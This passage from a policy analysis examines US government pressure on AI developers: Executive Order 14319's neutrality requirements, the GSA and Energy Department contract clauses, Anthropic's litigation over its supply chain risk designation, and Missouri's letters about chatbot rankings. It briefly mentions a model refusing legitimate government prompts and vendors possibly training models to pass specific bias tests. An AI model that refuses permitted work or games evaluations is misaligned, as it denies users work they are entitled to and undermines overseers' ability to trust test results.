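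Critics also worry about films that were never made. Secker lists several projects that the Pentagon turned down, including a documentary about the trials at Guantánamo Bay and a film about the Bermuda Triangle, and says that neither seems to have been completed. He suggests that a refusal can end a project. That may be true of films that depend on military equipment, but most proposed films never get made anyway, and officials said they disliked the writing in the Bermuda Triangle script.

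*Fields of Fire* is a better-documented example. James Webb, a Marine veteran and former navy secretary, wanted to film his Vietnam novel with military helicopters and extras. The office refused in 1993 because of the script's "negative portrayals." Webb submitted a revised version in 1999, and production still hadn't begun in January 2000. The database doesn't record whether he had other trouble raising money or finding a studio, so it's unclear how much the refusal contributed to the delay.

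Some filmmakers avoid the process. A Washington lobbyist advised the makers of *The Boys in Company C* (1978), a Vietnam film with undisciplined troops and incompetent leaders, not to bother asking the Marines for help, but they made the film anyway. A more cautious studio might have dropped the troublesome scenes before any official saw them, and the military's files would then contain neither a request nor an objection.

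Television gives officials more chances to apply pressure, because a series constantly needs new scripts. According to internal reports that Secker obtained, officials objected to an episode of *NCIS: New Orleans* that portrayed former Army Rangers as "killers for hire." The producers replied that they were removing the references to the Rangers.

*The Code*, a 2019 CBS drama about Marine lawyers, began without military support, and its showrunner turned down several offers of help. Marine leaders saw early episodes before they aired and complained. According to the reports, CBS then indicated "a desire to correct the problems in future episodes" by accepting assistance. Secker says the series abandoned its more controversial stories, including a widow's lawsuit against the Marine Corps, and that CBS canceled it a few months later. Writing for the Russian state broadcaster RT, he concluded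 that the Pentagon had "sabotaged" the show. The reports support the narrower claim that CBS offered to change the series after Marine leaders complained. They don't explain the cancellation, and networks often cancel new dramas.

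## What do American purchasing rules ask of a model's answers?

The federal government can influence AI models by buying them, much as the Pentagon influences films by lending equipment. Since July 2025 it has made ideological neutrality a condition of those purchases. Officials have since added that condition to, or removed it from, six more documents, and a vendor that met one version would not necessarily meet the next.

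### The order and its two principles

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. The order directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two *Unbiased AI Principles*. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

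The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

Under that exception, a developer can keep some judgments in its model if it is open about them. The order told the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. But the exception applies only to the rule about built-in judgments, so a company that published a policy of promoting diversity might still break the rule against favoring a dogma.

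DEI is the only dogma the order names. Its description of DEI ranges from suppressing facts about race or sex to the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An assistant can hardly explain research on hiring discrimination without mentioning those concepts. The order doesn't forbid mentioning them, but it gives developers no way to distinguish explanation from manipulation. It names no belief associated with the political right, so a developer could easily guess that left-leaning answers were more likely to cause trouble.

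The order's examples mix two kinds of complaint. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them, a factual error that any customer might object to. In another, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would probably find that answer absurd, but it concerns a moral question and can't be judged by historical accuracy.

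### What vendors have to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the memo, M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI." An agency can therefore copy the memo's language into a contract without naming anyone's beliefs, but the omission doesn't make DEI acceptable, because the order still applies.

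The memo relies mainly on paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Big developers already tend to produce most of this for their commercial customers.

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use of the model justifies it, as a public chatbot might. It can request the system prompt, particularly any instructions about questions on which reliable information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation." It can ask what kinds of answers the filters block. It can ask for the results of bias tests, such as *prompt pairs*, in which a tester asks matching questions about opposite political sides and compares the answers.

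The memo sets no passing score for any of these tests. Officials read the documents and decide whether the model is neutral enough for the job, so one agency could accept a model that another rejects. Vought allows for some variation, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment," so that they can justify withholding money or ending the contract if a vendor fails to meet them. Termination is meant for a vendor that refuses to correct a problem, not for one that produces a single bad answer. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses its contract this way after a reasonable period to fix the fault must also pay decommissioning costs, the expense of removing its model from the agency's systems.

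M-26-04 exempts national security systems, a category that includes much intelligence and military work, but encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. It also doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to models they obtain under a free, open-source license, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, while the order has no expiry date.

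An agency may choose to ask whether anyone has modified the model to comply with a regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government." The wording would cover Chinese censorship rules, European privacy law and, if officials read it literally, the laws of California. A vendor that answers yes has not broken any rule, whereas a filmmaker who has accepted certain Chinese demands can't get the Pentagon's help.

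### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a clause it adopts can reach many vendors. The agency published a first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026. The clause could apply widely because GSA could add it to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

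The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. It also left out the order's exception for judgments that users can see, so a vendor could no longer cite a published specification to justify keeping an ideological judgment in its model. But vendors only had to make "commercial efforts" to comply, a phrase GSA did not define.

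Under another term, the AI system was not to refuse to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies," though vendors would not have to retrain the model to comply. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, interpreted the term as aimed at system prompts, safety filters and restrictions on use. An assistant that declined to take a position on abortion because of its developer's policy could have broken this term even if it was neutral between the political parties.

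GSA published a second draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two drafts for the law firm Jenner & Block and found that GSA had dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI, and had narrowed the clause in most other respects. But GSA had made the neutrality requirement stricter. The new draft required vendors to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts, and listed ways someone might introduce ideology into a model, including through the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the system prompt.

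### What the companies objected to

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Many complaints came from businesses that build products on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that such contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality." A firm that sells an agency a document search tool may be able to write the tool's system prompt, but it usually can't inspect or change the model's training data.

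The coalition raised a similar problem about foreign rules. Under GSA's version, contractors would have to report within 30 days of winning a contract whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign requirements, a question the budget office had left optional. The coalition said model developers typically don't tell their customers this, so contractors could be punished for failing to disclose something they had no way of finding out.

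Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data analysis company Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for a third party's model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed GSA's authority to issue one. The chipmaker Nvidia worried that contractors might have to avoid open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if their publishers had no connection to the government and so couldn't meet the clause's obligations. Some companies warned that they might sell to agencies through channels other than GSA.

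The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software firms, criticized the neutrality language itself. The June draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding "partisan or ideological judgements" through methods such as training-data selection. The association argued that virtually every model would violate this rule, because every developer selects training data.

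That claim goes too far, because a developer can choose data without a partisan purpose. The association's point about uncertainty is better. If a developer removed racist websites from its training data as quality control, a hostile official might still call it an ideological judgment. A contractor building on someone else's open-weight model would be in a worse position, because it couldn't prove why the original developer had left anything out.

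The association also objected to secret tests. The June draft let officials run their own assessments at any time without revealing their methods, unless they used the results against the vendor. The association conceded a reason for some secrecy, since companies might otherwise train their models to pass a particular test. It asked for a general description of the tests at signing and reasonable time to fix any failure. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and a chance to correct the problem among the protections GSA had already added in June, but the association noted that the draft set no minimum period.

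Civil liberties groups opposed the same language for different reasons. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, which they considered badly defined.

### What the final version kept

GSA then issued the clause as a *class deviation*, an authorized departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on October 1 that contracting officers could use the clause immediately. It became mandatory on October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it to its main set of government-wide contracts on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow.

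Most of the neutrality language is gone. The vendor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. This requirement is close to the order's truth-seeking principle but does not include the order's second principle.

| | March draft | June draft | October deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
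| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Rule on ideology | No favoring of dogmas, with DEI as the example | No favoring of "ideological dogma"; lists ways of embedding it | No general ban |
| Government testing | At any time, with no duty to reveal methods | At any time; methods revealed only if used against the vendor | Still allowed |
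| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The companies won more than weaker wording and a cap on costs. The clause no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, and it binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. A GSA spokesperson credited "stakeholder feedback," and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, also reported that GSA had made changes some industry groups wanted. The drafts, the objections and the revised text are all public, and they show that companies changed the government's demand.

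They did not get everything they wanted. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content," a phrase kept from the March draft. Because the content must be unsolicited, this tests what a model says by default. Vendors must also supply documents about the Unbiased AI Principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists the principles. And officials no longer have to wait for a performance problem to suspend a model.

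In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) collected reactions from critics of the drafts. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was less satisfied. She supports testing for bias, but she feared that officials could label some view "ideological" and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still left an official "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor, though less than before.

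That leeway could be important because suspension doesn't depend on a failed test. An official who dislikes a model's account of the president's record need not prove that the account is biased before pausing use of the model. Ordinary customers can also stop using a product for any reason, but the vendor may not be able to tell whether a suspension is a judgment about quality or a reaction to a particular answer.

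### Agencies that still ask for neutrality

The executive order and the budget office's memo remain in force despite GSA's retreat. Agencies must still include terms on both principles when they buy language models, so a vendor selling through GSA may face the neutrality requirement again in an individual agency's order.

No American purchasing text comes closer to regulating default narratives by name than the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8. The department's own clause covers a model's "default behavior." Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint."

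This version is more even-handed than the order because it doesn't single out any dogma. It is also very hard to obey literally. The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a truthful answer puts it at a disadvantage. The same clause requires factual accuracy, so officials presumably don't expect false balance, but the text has no rule for which principle takes priority when they conflict.

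To back the clause, the department requires contractors to test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the system still complies. They must warn officials before changing training sources, safety policies or moderation in ways likely to affect neutrality. If officials find systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense, including by adjusting the model. A contractor that doesn't may lose payments, have some functions suspended or receive a bad performance record, which could hurt its chances of winning later contracts. For now, the department has left out the management contracts under which outside organizations run most of its laboratories.

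The Pentagon issued its guidance on October 20, the day after GSA's weaker clause became mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, wrote in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. The memo came with three templates: a form for choosing how much a vendor must disclose, wording for requests to vendors, and wording for the contract. Each part of the military can adapt the templates to its own purchases.

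A developer that sells the same model to several agencies could therefore face different duties. One agency might require reasonable efforts at accuracy, while another might require strict neutrality toward every viewpoint. A cautious company might prepare to meet the strictest requirement.

### May a buyer refuse a slanted product?

The administration defends these rules as purchasing decisions rather than regulation. The executive order states that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private marketplace, but that it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to "ideological agendas."

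Much of this is reasonable. Civil servants may use a model to summarize evidence or answer letters from the public, and people of every political persuasion pay for the service. If a benefits office's chatbot volunteered opinions on abortion, a citizen could reasonably complain, whichever side it took. A private company would be unlikely to buy a customer-service assistant that lectured its customers. Agencies also have to specify what they want from a product, and accuracy and nonpartisanship are sensible requirements.

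The government has a conflict of interest as a buyer because the assistants it pays for also answer questions about it. Unlike a company buying office software, it has a stake in how an assistant describes the effects of a tariff or the honesty of an official. The budget office's memo doesn't require any independent body to decide what counts as neutral. Officials choose the tests, judge the results and decide whether to keep paying. Similarly, the Pentagon's film office can say that it lends ships only to accurate films, but the Pentagon decides which portrayals of itself are accurate.

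The case for the buyer is therefore stronger for some versions of the rules than for others. The October clause requires accuracy, which an outsider can check against evidence, while the order's ban on "dogmas such as DEI" requires a vendor to accept the government's opinion about which beliefs are dogmas. The Constitution still limits what officials may demand when the government is a customer, but how far it allows them to attach such conditions to government money is a separate question.

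### Do federal terms reach the consumer product?

None of these documents requires a company to change the assistant it sells to the public, but a company might do so anyway if it finds one model easier to maintain than two.

The cost of complying depends on where the developer makes the change. Rozenshtein argues that a special system prompt is far cheaper than retraining, and several of the government's terms fit that argument. The budget office's memo mentions "customizable system instructions" added to a model's existing prompts. The test in the March draft would have applied to the AI system "as deployed and configured for government users," so the consumer version could have failed it without consequence. A company could meet terms like these by adding instructions for federal customers and leaving the underlying model unchanged.

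Other terms cover how a model is developed as well as how an agency sets it up. The executive order concerns development, the June draft covered training data, and the October clause covers how a vendor designs, trains and configures the model. Under the Energy Department's clause, the cure for repeated inaccurate answers may include "additional training or tuning." If a slant comes from pre-training, a developer is unlikely to build a second model from scratch for one customer. It could fine-tune a separate copy for the government, but it would have to repeat and retest that work for each new model, and changing the shared model might eventually be cheaper.

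Under the March draft, the government would own any customization a vendor made specifically for it, and the vendor could not use that work for anyone else. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft would still have required vendors to hand over such work. This kind of rule keeps a government-only model from becoming a consumer product, but it also gives a company a reason to make useful changes in its general model instead, where it would normally keep the rights to them.

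The rules could also influence routine updates. Under the October clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. A developer that updates one underlying model for all its customers would have to consider how federal officials might react to each release, including changes it made for consumers, and this could discourage a change even if no one in government mentioned it.

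There is good evidence that separate government versions exist. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes "government-tuned" versions of leading models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. They can be noticeably different to use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

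But the official was complaining about missing features, because GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the assistant to an email inbox. Vincent's report doesn't describe how the companies tuned the models or whether the models answer political questions differently. It shows that companies can keep a government product separate from a consumer one, but it doesn't show that they have done so to keep the neutrality rules from affecting their consumer products.

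There is less evidence that the terms have spread. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors in July to examine how their systems handle "politically and socially sensitive queries" and to discuss compliance with the companies that supply their models before GSA finished the clause. If contractors followed that advice, developers would have heard about federal expectations from their own customers, possibly before any official contacted them, and could plausibly have begun to comply in anticipation. But this was only legal advice, and three months later GSA removed most of the language that prompted it.

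The Brookings quizzes showed no significant political shift in consumer chatbots other than Grok. That result is equally consistent with companies limiting their changes to government versions and with companies changing nothing. To find out which happened, a researcher would need to compare the answers of the government and consumer versions of one model. Federal officials are in the best position to do this, but under the March draft their test data and methods would be government property, which they would not have to share.

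## What happens to a developer that refuses the government's terms?

A vendor that rejects a federal contract term normally just loses the sale. In 2026 Anthropic lost much more after it refused terms from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute was over military use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, not over Claude's opinions or its answers to political questions. But it is the best-documented example of what an American AI company risks by refusing, because Anthropic sued in two courts and the government had to defend its reasons in both.

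### From a contract term to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a looser usage policy than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

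That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The pressure therefore had some effect before the threats began, though Anthropic's concessions covered what customers could do with Claude, not how it answered questions.

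On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential.

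Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. In his post, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, and complained about the "ideological whims of Big Tech."

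Trump had also used "woke" in the title of his 2025 order on ideological neutrality, which concerns the answers a model gives. Here he applied the word to a company that had refused to allow two military uses of its product. An official who calls an AI company woke may therefore have no objection to anything its assistant says.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael's memo justifying the designation, written two days earlier, had called Anthropic a "hostile party."

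### What the refusal cost

Civilian agencies acted within days, although the dispute was about military and surveillance uses. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

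Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater," though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A threat to drop a supplier is much more credible when another is ready to replace it.

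Anthropic's losses are harder to quantify. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a March motion for emergency relief, Anthropic gave the court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but this was not a tally of actual losses. In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

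The government's boycott was also far from complete. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and July. The Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" it. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together." A day later, Michael posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk."

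Military contractors had to work out how much business they could still do with Anthropic. In court, Justice Department lawyers took a narrower position than Hegseth had in public. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Cautious contractors might stop using Claude anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, told FedScoop that companies might avoid it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target."

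A film studio that can't reach an agreement with the Pentagon loses the use of the Pentagon's ships and aircraft. Hegseth's announcement was more like telling every navy supplier to stop doing business with the studio.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the case about the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

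The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a supply chain risk. It is the risk that anyone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function," extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, to spy through it or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

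Such a law would obviously cover a foreign spy who hides a back door in equipment. Anthropic argued that the definition requires bad intent, but the majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. A supplier with good motives can do both. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

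According to the majority, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, such as blocking it from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on its constitution, which includes principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. One known incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, looks fairly minor. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem.

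The two restrictions that caused the dispute existed only as contract terms. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the military used Claude, or shut down a copy once the military had installed it. The D.C. majority was more concerned about the next version. Anthropic trains every new model and could change its behavior, and the Pentagon needs new models because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon tests new models before approving them, which should reduce this risk, though no tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in a war.

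The judges also worried that nobody can fully predict a model's behavior. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every large language model, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's was no riskier than the others. That unpredictability therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

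The majority found a more specific reason in a dispute about a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in the operation, and officials said the questions made them doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection.

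Anthropic's free speech claim failed because the majority did not accept that its speech had caused the exclusion. In the passage published by Reason, Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company. But although Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, the Pentagon had kept trying to expand the relationship, and it continued to negotiate after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term that he considered essential, and the majority read his insults as rhetoric surrounding a complaint about that term.

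This argument from timing is reasonable but not conclusive. Amodei's refusal was both a business decision and a public criticism of the Pentagon, so the dates don't establish which provoked Hegseth. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. This is direct evidence that officials held the company's public statements against it, even if the contract dispute alone would have led to the same result.

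### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," and she argued that it should cover similar behavior. She also relied on legislative history, and CCIA quotes her conclusion that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." Anthropic had written its restrictions into a contract and defended them openly.

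Her reading fits a law about sabotage better, although one item on the list, "extract data," doesn't obviously require malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Henderson was also concerned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic, she wrote, would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." CCIA fears that a company's ordinary, openly stated license terms could now count against it.

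Henderson concluded that the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment, and she expressed no view on that question. The panel's free speech ruling has the support of the other two judges.

### The case Anthropic won

On August 27, a month before the D.C. ruling, Lin decided the California case largely in Anthropic's favor. She set aside Hegseth's designation under the other law, section 3252 of title 10. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, and it is much harder to apply to a company that openly refuses a contract term. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

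Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them. Hegseth probably would not have threatened to force the company to supply its model, nor would Michael have written that a deal was close, if they had feared sabotage. The government was also still discussing how to use Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier, but not that it could impose "sweeping penalties" on a critic.

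The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The wording of the two laws can explain why only one designation survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motives. However, the courts were judging different actions. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which went well beyond replacing a supplier and looked more like punishment. The D.C. judges were reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

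On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and ignores evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also objects that it received no warning before the exclusion and had less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations get. The panel had considered any error over notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

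The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law is still in force. Predictions about the dispute warrant caution. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation a "show of force that will not stick," which has so far proved right in one court and wrong in the other.

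### Would the ruling cover a model's answers?

The Anthropic case did not involve a Pentagon demand that an assistant describe a war in a particular way, so any conclusion about how the ruling would apply to a developer that refused such a demand is an inference.

The majority's definitions could easily cover a developer that refuses to change its model's political answers. A developer that trains a model to give balanced answers is controlling how it operates, and a model that doesn't give the answer an official wants is declining to grant something. The developer's good motives would not matter. The training in values that the majority described also affects how a model handles politics. The government could reuse its successful defense against the free speech claim by arguing that it excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Henderson's warning about the Pentagon's demands also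 extends beyond weapons.

The defense secretary would still have to find a risk to national security and rule out milder measures. That is easier when a model might refuse an order during combat than when an office assistant won't praise a policy. But the majority might not examine the finding very closely, given its deference to the Pentagon.

The free speech defense would be harder to reuse. In Anthropic's case, the majority could separate the company's advocacy from the term it rejected because the term was about military uses. If the term dictated answers, rejecting it would mean refusing to convey the government's message. A court would then have to decide whether the government may demand that a company convey its message, and finding that the company had turned down a contract term wouldn't settle that question. The majority's interpretation of the supply chain law therefore seems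 more likely than its free speech ruling to extend to political answers.

Even a developer that expected to win in court would have to consider the delay. Agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, while Anthropic needed a month to get a preliminary injunction and six months to get a judgment.

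## What can officials do without a contract, and where does the law stop them?

Anthropic had federal contracts to lose, but officials can also pressure companies that sell nothing to the government. They can send a letter, demand documents or announce how they plan to enforce an existing law. American officials have tried all three on chatbot makers. In one case, a company withdrew a model from a public tool within days.

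### Missouri's complaint about a ranking

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to American Thinker's *'Show us the code'* (2025), he relied on a test by MRC Free Speech America, a group that campaigns against what it considers censorship by technology companies. The group had asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Most put Donald Trump last, and one refused to answer.

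The press release *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* says the Missouri Attorney General asked the companies whether they had coached their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently. He also demanded all their internal records on how they select or censor inputs, and documents explaining why the chatbots appeared to "deliberately down rank" leaders such as Trump. The companies could easily guess which ranking he would prefer, although he did not demand a new one.

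Bailey backed the letters with Missouri's consumer protection law, which lets him investigate deceptive business practices. He also raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor" that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That threat was weaker because a state official can't repeal a federal protection, and the safe harbor may never have covered text that a company's own model generates.

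A deception claim normally needs a false or misleading statement. Ranking presidents on antisemitism requires an opinion about which of their actions count and how much, though Bailey called the prompt a "straightforward historical question." His evidence for Trump was that he moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Someone else could reasonably give more weight to events inside the United States. Bailey also complained that chatbots got facts about America's founding wrong. That complaint fits consumer law better because a statement about a date, for example, can be false.

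Microsoft's inclusion is odd because Bailey accused all four companies' chatbots of giving misleading answers but named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last. Microsoft's Copilot may have been the one that refused to answer, in which case refusing did not protect the company.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. Bailey has since left office without suing. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters, because officials can use embarrassing internal emails to shame a company into changing its policies. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, noted that Missouri had sued the Biden administration over the same kind of informal pressure.

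### Letters from Congress

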